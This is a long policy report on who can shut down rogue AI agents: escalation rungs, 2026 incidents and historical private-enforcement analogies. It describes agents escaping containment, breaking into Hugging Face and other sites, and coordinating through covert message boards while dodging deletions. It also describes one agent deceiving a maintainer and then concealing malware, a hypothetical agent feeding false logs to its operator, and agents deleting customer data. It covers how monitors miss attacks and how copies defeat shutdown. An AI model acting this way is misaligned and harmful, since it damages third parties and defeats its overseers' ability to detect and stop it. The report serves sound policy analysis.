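# Private and public authority to shut down rogue AI systems

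## What does shutting down an AI system involve, and who is able to do it?

Shutting down an AI system means taking any step that stops it from acting, from suspending one customer's account to turning off a model for every user. Several parties can take at least some of these steps: the company that trained the model, the business that uses it, the owner of the machines it runs on, the firms that supply those machines with network connections and electricity, and the state. The question of which of them should have the legal authority to do so became pressing in 2026, when AI agents broke into third parties' computer systems and a US government order took two leading models offline.

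### Models, agents, deployers and hosts

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sets through training. The file does nothing until a computer loads and runs it. Engineers call this serving the model. An agent is a model with added software that lets it act. It can open websites, run commands, send messages or edit files, over many steps and with little human input. The deployer is the company or person who puts the model or agent to work. The host is the cloud or data-centre company whose machines run it.

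One company sometimes fills most of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent, writes the surrounding software and can see the setting in which the agent works. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, shares these roles with other companies. Its business customers build their own agents from its templates, and OpenAI supplies the underlying models. On platforms like this, the platform company cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so neither fully controls the resulting agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all of them ran on three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

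A deployed system is one in active use by its developer or a customer, rather than one still in training or under test. But a system can reach outsiders before it is deployed. In the three large incidents of 2026, agents did so from sandboxes, software enclosures that are supposed to keep them away from the outside world.

A rogue AI system is one that pursues actions its developer or operator did not intend or authorise. The term does not imply motive or consciousness, though people often read both into it. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, applies it to everyday products, such as an agent that published an attack on a software engineer after he rejected its code. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the term is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures more important issues. Those issues likely include human conduct, since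 the same article notes that OpenAI seems to have known about one of the incidents for many months without disclosing it. The objection is particularly relevant to shutdown because "rogue" suggests that nobody is in charge, when most agents are configured and paid for by a company. The term is acceptable as a description of what a system does, provided it is not used to decide who should have prevented it.

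### Ability, right, duty and the power to compel

People discussing an AI "kill switch" tend to conflate four things: the technical ability to stop a system, the legal right to stop it, the duty to stop it, and the power to make somebody else stop it. These often belong to different people.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." But a technician who can reach the cable may have no right to pull it. The machine may belong to a customer, the contract may promise uninterrupted service, and the data centre may owe damages if the shutdown proves unwarranted.

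The right to shut down an AI system does not oblige anyone to do so either. Vermeer doubts that companies would use a switch even where one is simple to build, because stopping a system carries operational costs and helps competitors. A legal duty would change those incentives. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that was still in committee in mid-September 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. That obligation is separate from any duty to use the ability in a particular case.

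A government can have the power to order a shutdown without being able to carry it out. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Officials could not cut off access themselves and relied on Anthropic to do it. The company could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

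Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Part of the difficulty is that a good response needs AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and regulators to act together, and none of them has authority or control across all the domains involved (Mengesha 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*).

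### The six rungs

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives the most detailed account of who can do what. It arranges the possible responses inside the United States in six steps, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or no human watches closely enough |
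| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Facility shutdown | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre operator | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
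| 6 | Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

Monitoring does little harm to bystanders beyond the occasional false alarm, and every later step depends on it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they have to pause it even if they are undecided. OpenAI says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

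In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic described running its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed those attacks for the test, so the results don't estimate how often real misbehaviour goes undetected, but they do show that a developer with strong reasons to watch can miss a lot. Smaller deployers may not monitor use at all. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents in their index had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. Even when monitoring raises an alarm, somebody has to decide what it means. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds in the industry's published safety frameworks for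 when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

On the second rung, a developer or cloud provider cuts the agent's connections and cancels its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let it into other systems. The more precisely the operator can target the shutdown, the fewer innocent users it affects. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Many products offer less control. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four run autonomously with no documented stop option. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so halting one bad agent also halts the ones doing ordinary work. A tool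 that blocks credentials also can't block those the operator doesn't know about, and according to Colgan and colleagues, agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators.

A developer that turns off a model stops it for everyone who gets it through the developer's own service. Almost all the leading agents rely on three model families, so turning one off would stop unrelated products from unrelated companies at the same time. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between model providers, which reduces the disruption but could also keep a misbehaving agent running after its original model is turned off.

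At the fourth rung, the data centre's operator makes the decision. Many data centres are colocation centres, where separate customers rent space and power for their own machines. The operator can switch off one customer's racks, which harms that customer and anyone who relies on it, or the whole building, which harms every tenant. A court can order an unwilling operator to act, but getting the order takes time.

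If the operator will not or cannot act, the state can try to cut the site off from the internet by ordering the carriers that serve the building, and the exchanges where networks meet, to disconnect it. It would have to find every one of them, and anyone else who relies on those connections would lose service too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts containment measures into three classes of severity and puts network shutdown in the middle one, alongside denying a system computing power. Gruetzemacher expects the incident and the response together to cause extreme harm to society in that class and the one above it.

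Cutting the electricity may be the weakest of the six steps, though it is the one most people picture. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that US electricity law offers essentially no rapid way to do it. Even if the utility did cut the power, the machines might keep running, because data centres own generators so that they can survive losing the grid. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) describes the government asking East Coast sites to switch to their generators so that residents could run their air conditioning. Some sites barely treat the grid as their main supply any more. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power SpaceXAI's expansion, and *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on-site generation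 across the industry is moving from backup to permanent equipment.

Cutting a data centre's grid power can harm other electricity users even if it fails to stop the agent. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand balanced from moment to moment, and suddenly disconnecting a large data centre can upset that balance. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, treats the sudden loss of more than three gigawatts of data-centre load in Virginia as a reliability problem that current rules do not handle. Gruetzemacher notes that a wider blackout could affect people on life-support equipment.

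### A mid-sized firm and its agent

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify, rather than a civilisational emergency, in which officials might quickly brush legal obstacles aside. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, an online essay, covers a similar middle case, AI that is dangerous but still has weaknesses people can exploit. These are the cases in which it makes a practical difference who has the authority to shut a system down.

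In their example, a developer licenses a closed model, whose weights it does not publish, to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm fine-tunes the model, training it further on the firm's own material, and turns it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on capacity the firm leases in a colocation centre. Over several weeks, it gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete list of its access exists. It starts extracting payments, which it labels consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

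No single party has the knowledge, authority and means to stop the agent immediately. The developer knows the base model better than anyone, and its licence governs what the firm may build and sell. It might be entitled to end the licence, but that would not shut down the fine-tuned agent, and the developer has no operational control over the agent or the hardware. The firm has the right and the means to stop its own agent but does not know that it should. The data-centre operator could cut power to the racks, but the firm appears to be a customer in good standing. The hospitals and utilities may notice an intruder and can secure their own systems, but they have no right to interfere with anyone else's machines. A court could compel the firm or the operator to act, but only after an investigator has traced the agent to that data centre and persuaded a judge, and the agent would keep working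 in the meantime.

The scenario is invented, with details chosen to make the upper rungs fail. A firm that kept its logs where the agent could not alter them might stop the chain of failures early. Still, the commercial arrangement is ordinary, and the failures may share a cause. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the upper rungs can fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has turned the system's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree in time that control is lost. A capable system could cause any of these by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. In the example, the agent does this through false logs, without having to persuade anyone directly.

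### Copies and downloadable weights

All six rungs assume that somebody can find the machine and that stopping it stops the agent. Neither assumption holds if other copies exist. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer then has no account to suspend and no service to turn off. It can't rely on monitoring either, because users can alter the model and run it unobserved, a problem that Somani and colleagues raise for detection. The developer is in much the same position if someone steals closed weights or an agent copies them to outside machines.

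Rungs four to six work little better, because each requires knowing where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have produced it. The trend is towards more such sites, and Carnegie Mellon University expects some of the computing behind agents to move from a few large clouds to regional sites and customers' own servers. The Brown paper acknowledges in a footnote that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

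Successfully cutting off an AI system's network and power does not guarantee that it will stay shut down. Gruetzemacher separates containment from what he calls threat neutralisation, because a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices, ready to restart when the network and power come back. Whoever orders a shutdown must therefore decide when it is safe to end it, while hospitals and businesses wait to reconnect.

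One proposal is to build the control into the chip, so that it applies to whatever copy the chip is running. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a regular keep-alive message from the authorities and stop if it doesn't arrive. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a related scheme in which chips would need a valid licence to operate. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism.

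## Who stopped the AI agents that misbehaved in 2026?

Private organisations did almost all of the stopping, mostly late. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July. Hugging Face removed them from its systems, and six days later OpenAI began shutting down the agents still running on OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, but OpenAI's timeline records no order from any public authority. In several other incidents, the developer discovered the misbehaviour only by searching old records after the agents had finished.

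### The warnings before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and supplied the machines, and it had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It was the developer, deployer and host, so it didn't need anyone else's permission to stop the agents.

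In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent posting on a message board. Agents had improvised the board inside the service that supplied them with software packages. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

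A week later the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of the message board, although another team had seen it in May. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

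I find it hard to blame the June 27 decision on a lack of authority.

The responders had the right and the means to end the run, and they knew roughly what the agents were doing, but they judged that stopping was unnecessary. More legal power for OpenAI would not have changed the outcome that day. A duty to stop the run might have, and so might a more cautious outside body, if it had received the alert.

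### How Hugging Face got the agents out

The agents regained internet access on July 8. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, they first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

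Early on July 12, many of those agents stopped at once. *'Warning shots' for AI*, an overview from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the time at about 01:30 UTC and notes that the agents coordinating the others were among them. Wijk and colleagues found that the cut-off affected large parts of two batches with different start times, but they do not know why. The largest known drop in the number of attackers may therefore not have been caused by anyone's defence.

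The remaining agents kept going and copied some of Hugging Face's private source code early on July 13. Hugging Face locked them out that day. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later reconstruction, which ends with an action at 14:14 UTC, just under 58 hours after the first server exposed its secrets.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an AI-assisted monitoring system had flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company needed no special legal authority to do this because the systems were its own. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

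During what it calls its "counter-intervention", Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agents' logs from a sandbox outside its network. The agents had taken over the sandbox, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base. The logs made the detailed reconstruction possible. But a victim's right to defend its own machines does not obviously extend to collecting evidence from someone else's, and the legality of doing so would depend partly on the owner's consent.

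Other companies' safety rules also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which blocked many of its requests because the material contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. A private responder without the hardware to run such a model could have lost time.

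When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, it had told law enforcement agencies about it but did not know whose model was responsible. Forlini cites a Reuters report that the FBI was among those agencies, though the date is unclear and the FBI declined to comment. There is no sign that officials helped contain the agents.

### How OpenAI shut down the source

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. It had not yet connected the attack to its own agents, some of which were still active. Between July 13 and 19, agents turned to OpenAI's internal systems. Locking the attackers out had protected Hugging Face but had not stopped agents at the source.

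OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine in one of OpenAI's clusters. An agent solved the assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

On July 20, OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs. Its responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service. This evidence linked OpenAI's agents to what Hugging Face was investigating, and OpenAI announced the link on July 21.

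In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own infrastructure, but also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The later timeline suggests that the second statement gave OpenAI too much credit, since the alert came six days after Hugging Face had expelled the agents and three days after it had told the public.

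The shutdown then took more than a week to finish. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of internal models behind most of the attack and had locked away the weights. That report was evidently premature. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on July 29 it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

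| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert on June 27 | OpenAI starts stopping runs, July 19 | 22 days |
| First secrets leak from Hugging Face, July 11 | Last recorded agent action there, July 13 | 58 hours |
| Last recorded action at Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert on July 19 | 5 days 22 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | OpenAI makes the link, July 20 | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert on July 19 | OpenAI starts stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
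| OpenAI's alert on July 19 | Shutdown of the last known checkpoint, July 29 | 10 days |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI decided to act. A government would struggle to investigate, issue an order and have it obeyed in five and a half hours. It might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the discovery of the link, because an agency with both companies' records could have compared them. The final ten days had a more practical cause, as OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole company when it published its report in August. Even a developer with complete authority over its own models therefore could not switch them all off at once.

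These times come largely from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for the company, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but the terms of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues excluded OpenAI's response.

The shutdown was also unusually cheap because the main model was an internal prototype with no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, remained on sale. There was reason to treat it differently, since the public version had safeguards that the test version lacked. Still, the incident doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would turn off a product that brings in money.

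### The German wiki

An earlier swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over part of DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE dates the agents' first successful edit to May 24. They went on to make more than 15,000 edits, using the pages to exchange answers to their tasks and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

A moderator of the wiki noticed the agents in June and started deleting pages. The agents responded by creating backups. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) quotes a June 19 message in which an agent observed that the deletions seemed to be alphabetical and directed others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ". The moderator had the right to clean up the site but no way to reach the agents themselves. Closing the wiki to new edits might have worked, but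 it would also have shut out human contributors.

The agents stopped on June 22, 29 days after their first edit. The day before, the site had its first visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, who browsed as a person would. The researchers who later uncovered the episode inferred that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. The timing supports this inference, although a training run could also have ended by coincidence. If the researchers are right, some people at OpenAI already knew that agents were using an outside website as a message board when, six days later, the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue.

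The public learned of the incident on September 4, 74 days after the editing stopped, when Reuters published the story. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, researcher Cormac Slade Byrd and their colleagues had found the pages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. Reuters's sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but did not say when it had learned of it, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

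The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but did not say when. Nolan reports that the EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents, and two days for the most severe. It is unclear whether those deadlines applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that the EU code OpenAI signed covers security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit either category.

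Volunteers have since searched for more cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a Discord group called Swarmchasers that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and most of the finds are small. The volunteers can read what the agents posted, but for most of the sites they can't tell which company ran them, so the site's owner doesn't know whom to ask to shut the agents down.

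### Incidents that surfaced afterwards

The Hugging Face attack prompted other developers to check their records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on July 30 disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Meta then found that its models had done the same. Searching old logs can identify victims and prevent a repeat, but it happens too late to stop the original incident.

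Anthropic attributed its three cases to a configuration error at an outside evaluator. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* names the evaluator as Irregular, which had mistakenly given the models internet access. An OpenAI model tested by Irregular also found credentials and used them to operate a real website. None of these models had to break out of containment. Outside testing divided responsibility between the developer and the evaluator, and each could reasonably have expected the other to be watching.

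The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in its own tests. It deliberately connected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to the internet to test what they could do under realistic conditions. On August 4, it reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. When another person pointed out the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

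AISI's agents misbehaved at a far higher rate than Anthropic's, but the comparison means little because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's case does show that even a public body with specialist staff and no product to sell can fail to catch its agents before they act against outsiders. Transformer reports that detection took at least several days in every case known by early August, including AISI's, and months in some.

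Other incidents are less well documented. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 11 that its agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face incident, but said the agents had carried out only "benign tasks". It also lists an attack on an Australian government healthcare site, which did no significant damage.

| Incident | Who detected it | Who stopped it | Legal basis | Delay | Role of the state |
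|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, after many agents had stopped for unknown reasons | Control of its own systems | 58 hours from first leaked secrets to last recorded action | Received a report |
| Agents inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI | OpenAI | Control of its own models and machines | 22 days from the June alert, five and a half hours from the July 19 alert | No recorded part in the shutdown |
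| German wiki | A moderator, later outside researchers | Probably OpenAI | The moderator's control of the site, OpenAI's control of its agents | 29 days from first edit | European Commission received a report |
| Tests at Irregular | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nobody in time to prevent the intrusions | Evaluator's control of the test, developer's control of the model | At least several days to detect | None known |
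| Meta's models | Meta | Nobody, since Meta found out afterwards | Control of its own models | Unknown | None known |
| AISI's tests | AISI, though another person flagged the malware | Unclear | AISI's control of its own test | At least several days to detect | Ran the test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deleting customers' data | Probably the customers | Nobody in time | Customer's control of its own agent | Immediate harm | None known |

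The legal basis is much the same in every row because people stopped agents on systems they already controlled. None of these cases tested whether a private company may shut down an agent on someone else's machines, or whether a government can make an unwilling company shut one down.

### Few cases from commercial use

Most of the well-documented incidents arose in testing or training, but the last row of the table is an exception. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes GPT-5.6 Sol deleting customers' files and entire working databases without their consent. A coding agent also deleted the database of the company PocketOS. Shutdown authority does little in such cases because the damage is done as soon as the command runs. Backups and limits on what the agent may delete would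 help more.

In another case, a man asked his agent, built with the software OpenClaw, to book him into a gym class, and it hacked into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list. The deployer was a private individual who had made an ordinary request, and he had no obvious reason to check how the agent had made the booking. The gym could secure its own system but had no control over the agent.

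The shortage of commercial cases doesn't show that deployed agents misbehave less. Production safeguards probably prevent some incidents, and OpenAI says its own would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. But incidents in testing may also be easier to find, because developers keep detailed records of their tests and had a strong reason to search them after July. Many deployers may have no such records and no strong reason to look for incidents.

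An agent is also easiest to stop during testing, because the developer usually controls the model and often the machines, and no customer loses a service. The 2026 incidents provide almost no evidence about cases like the Brown example, in which several companies share control of an agent.

The 2026 incidents provide no evidence about who could stop a system that has no developer able to intervene. The Center for AI Safety cites an AISI finding that the best models with downloadable weights trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. On that estimate, outsiders could be running models comparable to those that attacked Hugging Face on their own computers by early 2027.

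## What does the older history of private law enforcement show?

Private enforcers can catch more offenders than public officials do, but they have done serious harm where no independent party checked whom they pursued. The 2026 incidents provide little evidence on this, because the companies involved mostly stopped agents on their own systems. Older cases are more useful because private people acted against others: thief-takers in England, Pinkerton agents in American labour disputes, and the bail agents who still pursue missing defendants in much of the United States.

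### Thief-takers and the price of a conviction

Eighteenth-century England had few police and almost no public prosecutors. The law obliged victims of serious crimes to prosecute, but many didn't, because prosecuting took time and money and could send a neighbour to the gallows. In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. It later extended the reward to cover burglars, counterfeiters and others, and from 1720 royal proclamations added £100 for street robbers in and around London. An artisan family spent about £40 a year, according to *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022).

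The state paid a reward only if the jury convicted on the full charge, not a lesser one. After a full conviction, payment was close to automatic. Clayton and Shoemaker found £40 rewards for 94.7% of the defendants fully convicted of highway robbery, burglary or housebreaking at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. The jury was therefore the main check, but it often relied on people who stood to profit. They note that between 1727 and 1731 the vast majority of witnesses named in the reports of these trials received a share of the reward.

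Jonathan Wild, who called himself the "Thief-taker General", made money both by returning stolen goods and by turning in thieves. He ran an office where victims could pay to recover their belongings. The Grub Street Project's *Jonathan Wild* describes how he planned the thefts himself, charged the owner for making enquiries, waited, and then announced that the missing article was available for a price. He was also responsible for prosecuting as many as 150 thieves between 1714 and 1724. The two businesses helped each other, since Wild could turn in any thief who crossed him and collect the reward.

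Officials knew that thief-takers were corrupt but tolerated them because they caught serious criminals. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to take money for returning stolen goods without prosecuting the thief. London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants* records that Wild was convicted under this law and executed in 1725.

Stephen McDaniel's gang went further by staging robberies and arranging the conviction of innocent men, a practice that came to light in 1754. In 1756 a court found four members guilty of encouraging two people to commit a robbery so that the gang could arrest the pair and claim the reward. The four escaped hanging, probably because officials wanted to play down the magistrates' part in the scandal.

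The government had already let the £100 rewards lapse in 1752, amid worries about perjury, but it kept paying the £40 ones until 1818. The number of £40 rewards rose from an average of about 117 a year in the periods that Clayton and Shoemaker sampled before the scandal to about 300 a year in 1780–84, though there was also a panic about crime and a surge in prosecutions in those later years.

Clayton and Shoemaker think historians have focused too much on corrupt reward-seekers. Seven people typically shared a reward, the median share of a £40 reward was £3 15s, and few recipients could have lived on the money. The rewards also led to more prosecutions, more full guilty verdicts and more death sentences, which was much of what Parliament wanted. But the McDaniel gang produced convictions too, and nobody knows how many of the extra defendants were guilty.

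Two later changes made false cases harder to bring. Judges began to let defence lawyers take part in London trials, partly because of thief-takers' testimony. In 1792, Parliament gave London constables salaries and put them under closer judicial supervision.

### The Pinkertons at Homestead

The Pinkerton agency hired out guards, detectives and labour spies to American companies. Its agents got paid if the employer was satisfied, even without a conviction.

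In 1892, Carnegie Steel locked its union workers out of the steelworks at Homestead, Pennsylvania. Henry Clay Frick, who ran the company, hired about 300 Pinkerton agents to secure the mill so that he could reopen it with replacement workers. The agents arrived by barge before dawn on July 6 and fought workers and townspeople for most of the day before surrendering. About ten people died, most of them workers.

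No court had approved the operation. The county sheriff sent a deputy along but had not sworn the agents in, so they had no official powers. Frick, who was himself a party to the dispute, decided that it called for an armed force. Juries later acquitted the strikers tried for murder, and no court convicted anyone from the company or the agency.

Pennsylvania's governor then sent about 8,500 state troops, who took over the town without a battle. The company reopened the mill under their protection and broke the strike. Public force was far less bloody here, but it achieved much the same result that Frick had sought by hiring a private force.

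After investigating the violence at Homestead, Congress passed the Anti-Pinkerton Act in 1893. The act, which is still in force, bars the federal government and the District of Columbia from employing anyone who works for the Pinkerton agency or a "similar organization". It does not stop a private company from hiring armed guards, so it would not have prevented the violence at Homestead. Several states passed their own laws against bringing in armed guards from elsewhere.

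In *Weinberger v. Equifax* (1977), a federal appeals court read even the federal ban narrowly, holding that an organisation counts as "similar" only if it offers quasi-military armed forces for hire. Federal agencies now routinely use private guards. Under the court's reading, the act would probably not cover a firm that disables rogue AI systems, whether for a business or a federal agency.

### Bail agents and missing defendants

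The evidence on commercial bail is much better. A defendant who cannot afford bail pays a fee to a bond dealer, who promises the court the full amount. If the defendant misses a court date, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to bring him back before losing the money. Dealers report that they need 95% of their clients to turn up to break even. They therefore ask relatives to co-sign, remind clients and sometimes clients' mothers of court dates, and either chase the clients who run or hire bounty hunters to do it.

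*The Fugitive* (2004) tests whether this works better than leaving the job to the police. Helland and Tabarrok used US Justice Department data from 1988 to 1996 on felony defendants in about 40 jurisdictions, sampled to represent the country's 75 most populous counties. They mainly compared 9,198 people released on commercial bonds with 20,944 released on their own recognizance, meaning a promise to return with no money at stake. The police are responsible for finding people in the second group who disappear.

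The raw figures favour the bond dealers, but judges don't assign types of release at random. Helland and Tabarrok therefore estimated how likely each defendant was to get each type, given the charge, criminal record, past failures to appear, age, sex, county and year. They then paired defendants who had almost identical estimated probabilities but received different types of release. The paired defendants should be alike on these recorded factors, so a difference in their behaviour is more plausibly due to the bond.

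| Outcome | Own recognizance | Commercial bond | Effect of the bond after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court at least once | 26% | 17% | 7.3 percentage points lower, a 28% reduction |
| Still missing after a year, among those who missed court | 32% | 21% | 17 percentage points lower, a 53% reduction |

Comparing commercial bonds with cash bail helps explain the second result. Defendants who paid their whole bail in cash appeared in court about as reliably as those with commercial bonds. Among defendants who missed court, though, a commercial bond cut the risk of staying missing by 64% relative to cash. Both groups had a financial reason to appear, but only the bonded defendants had a bond dealer who would lose money if nobody found them.

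Matching can't correct for things the data leave out, such as a dealer's hunch that a client will run. Helland and Tabarrok tried to get around this by studying people who were released on their own recognizance, arrested again and released a second time. About 8% of those released on recognizance both times became fugitives from the first case, compared with less than 2% of those who got a commercial bond the second time. The gap is large, but the groups contained only 191 and 134 people, and dealers could still have turned away the riskiest clients at the second release.

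Many police departments also barely tried to find people who had missed court, and California alone had more than 2.5 million unserved arrest warrants in 1998. Bail agents had more time for each case and, as Helland and Tabarrok describe the law, greater powers than the police. They could enter defendants' homes without a warrant, use deadly force if necessary and take defendants across state lines without extradition. The study measures the combined effect of the money, the time and the powers. A well-staffed police unit might have closed much of the gap.

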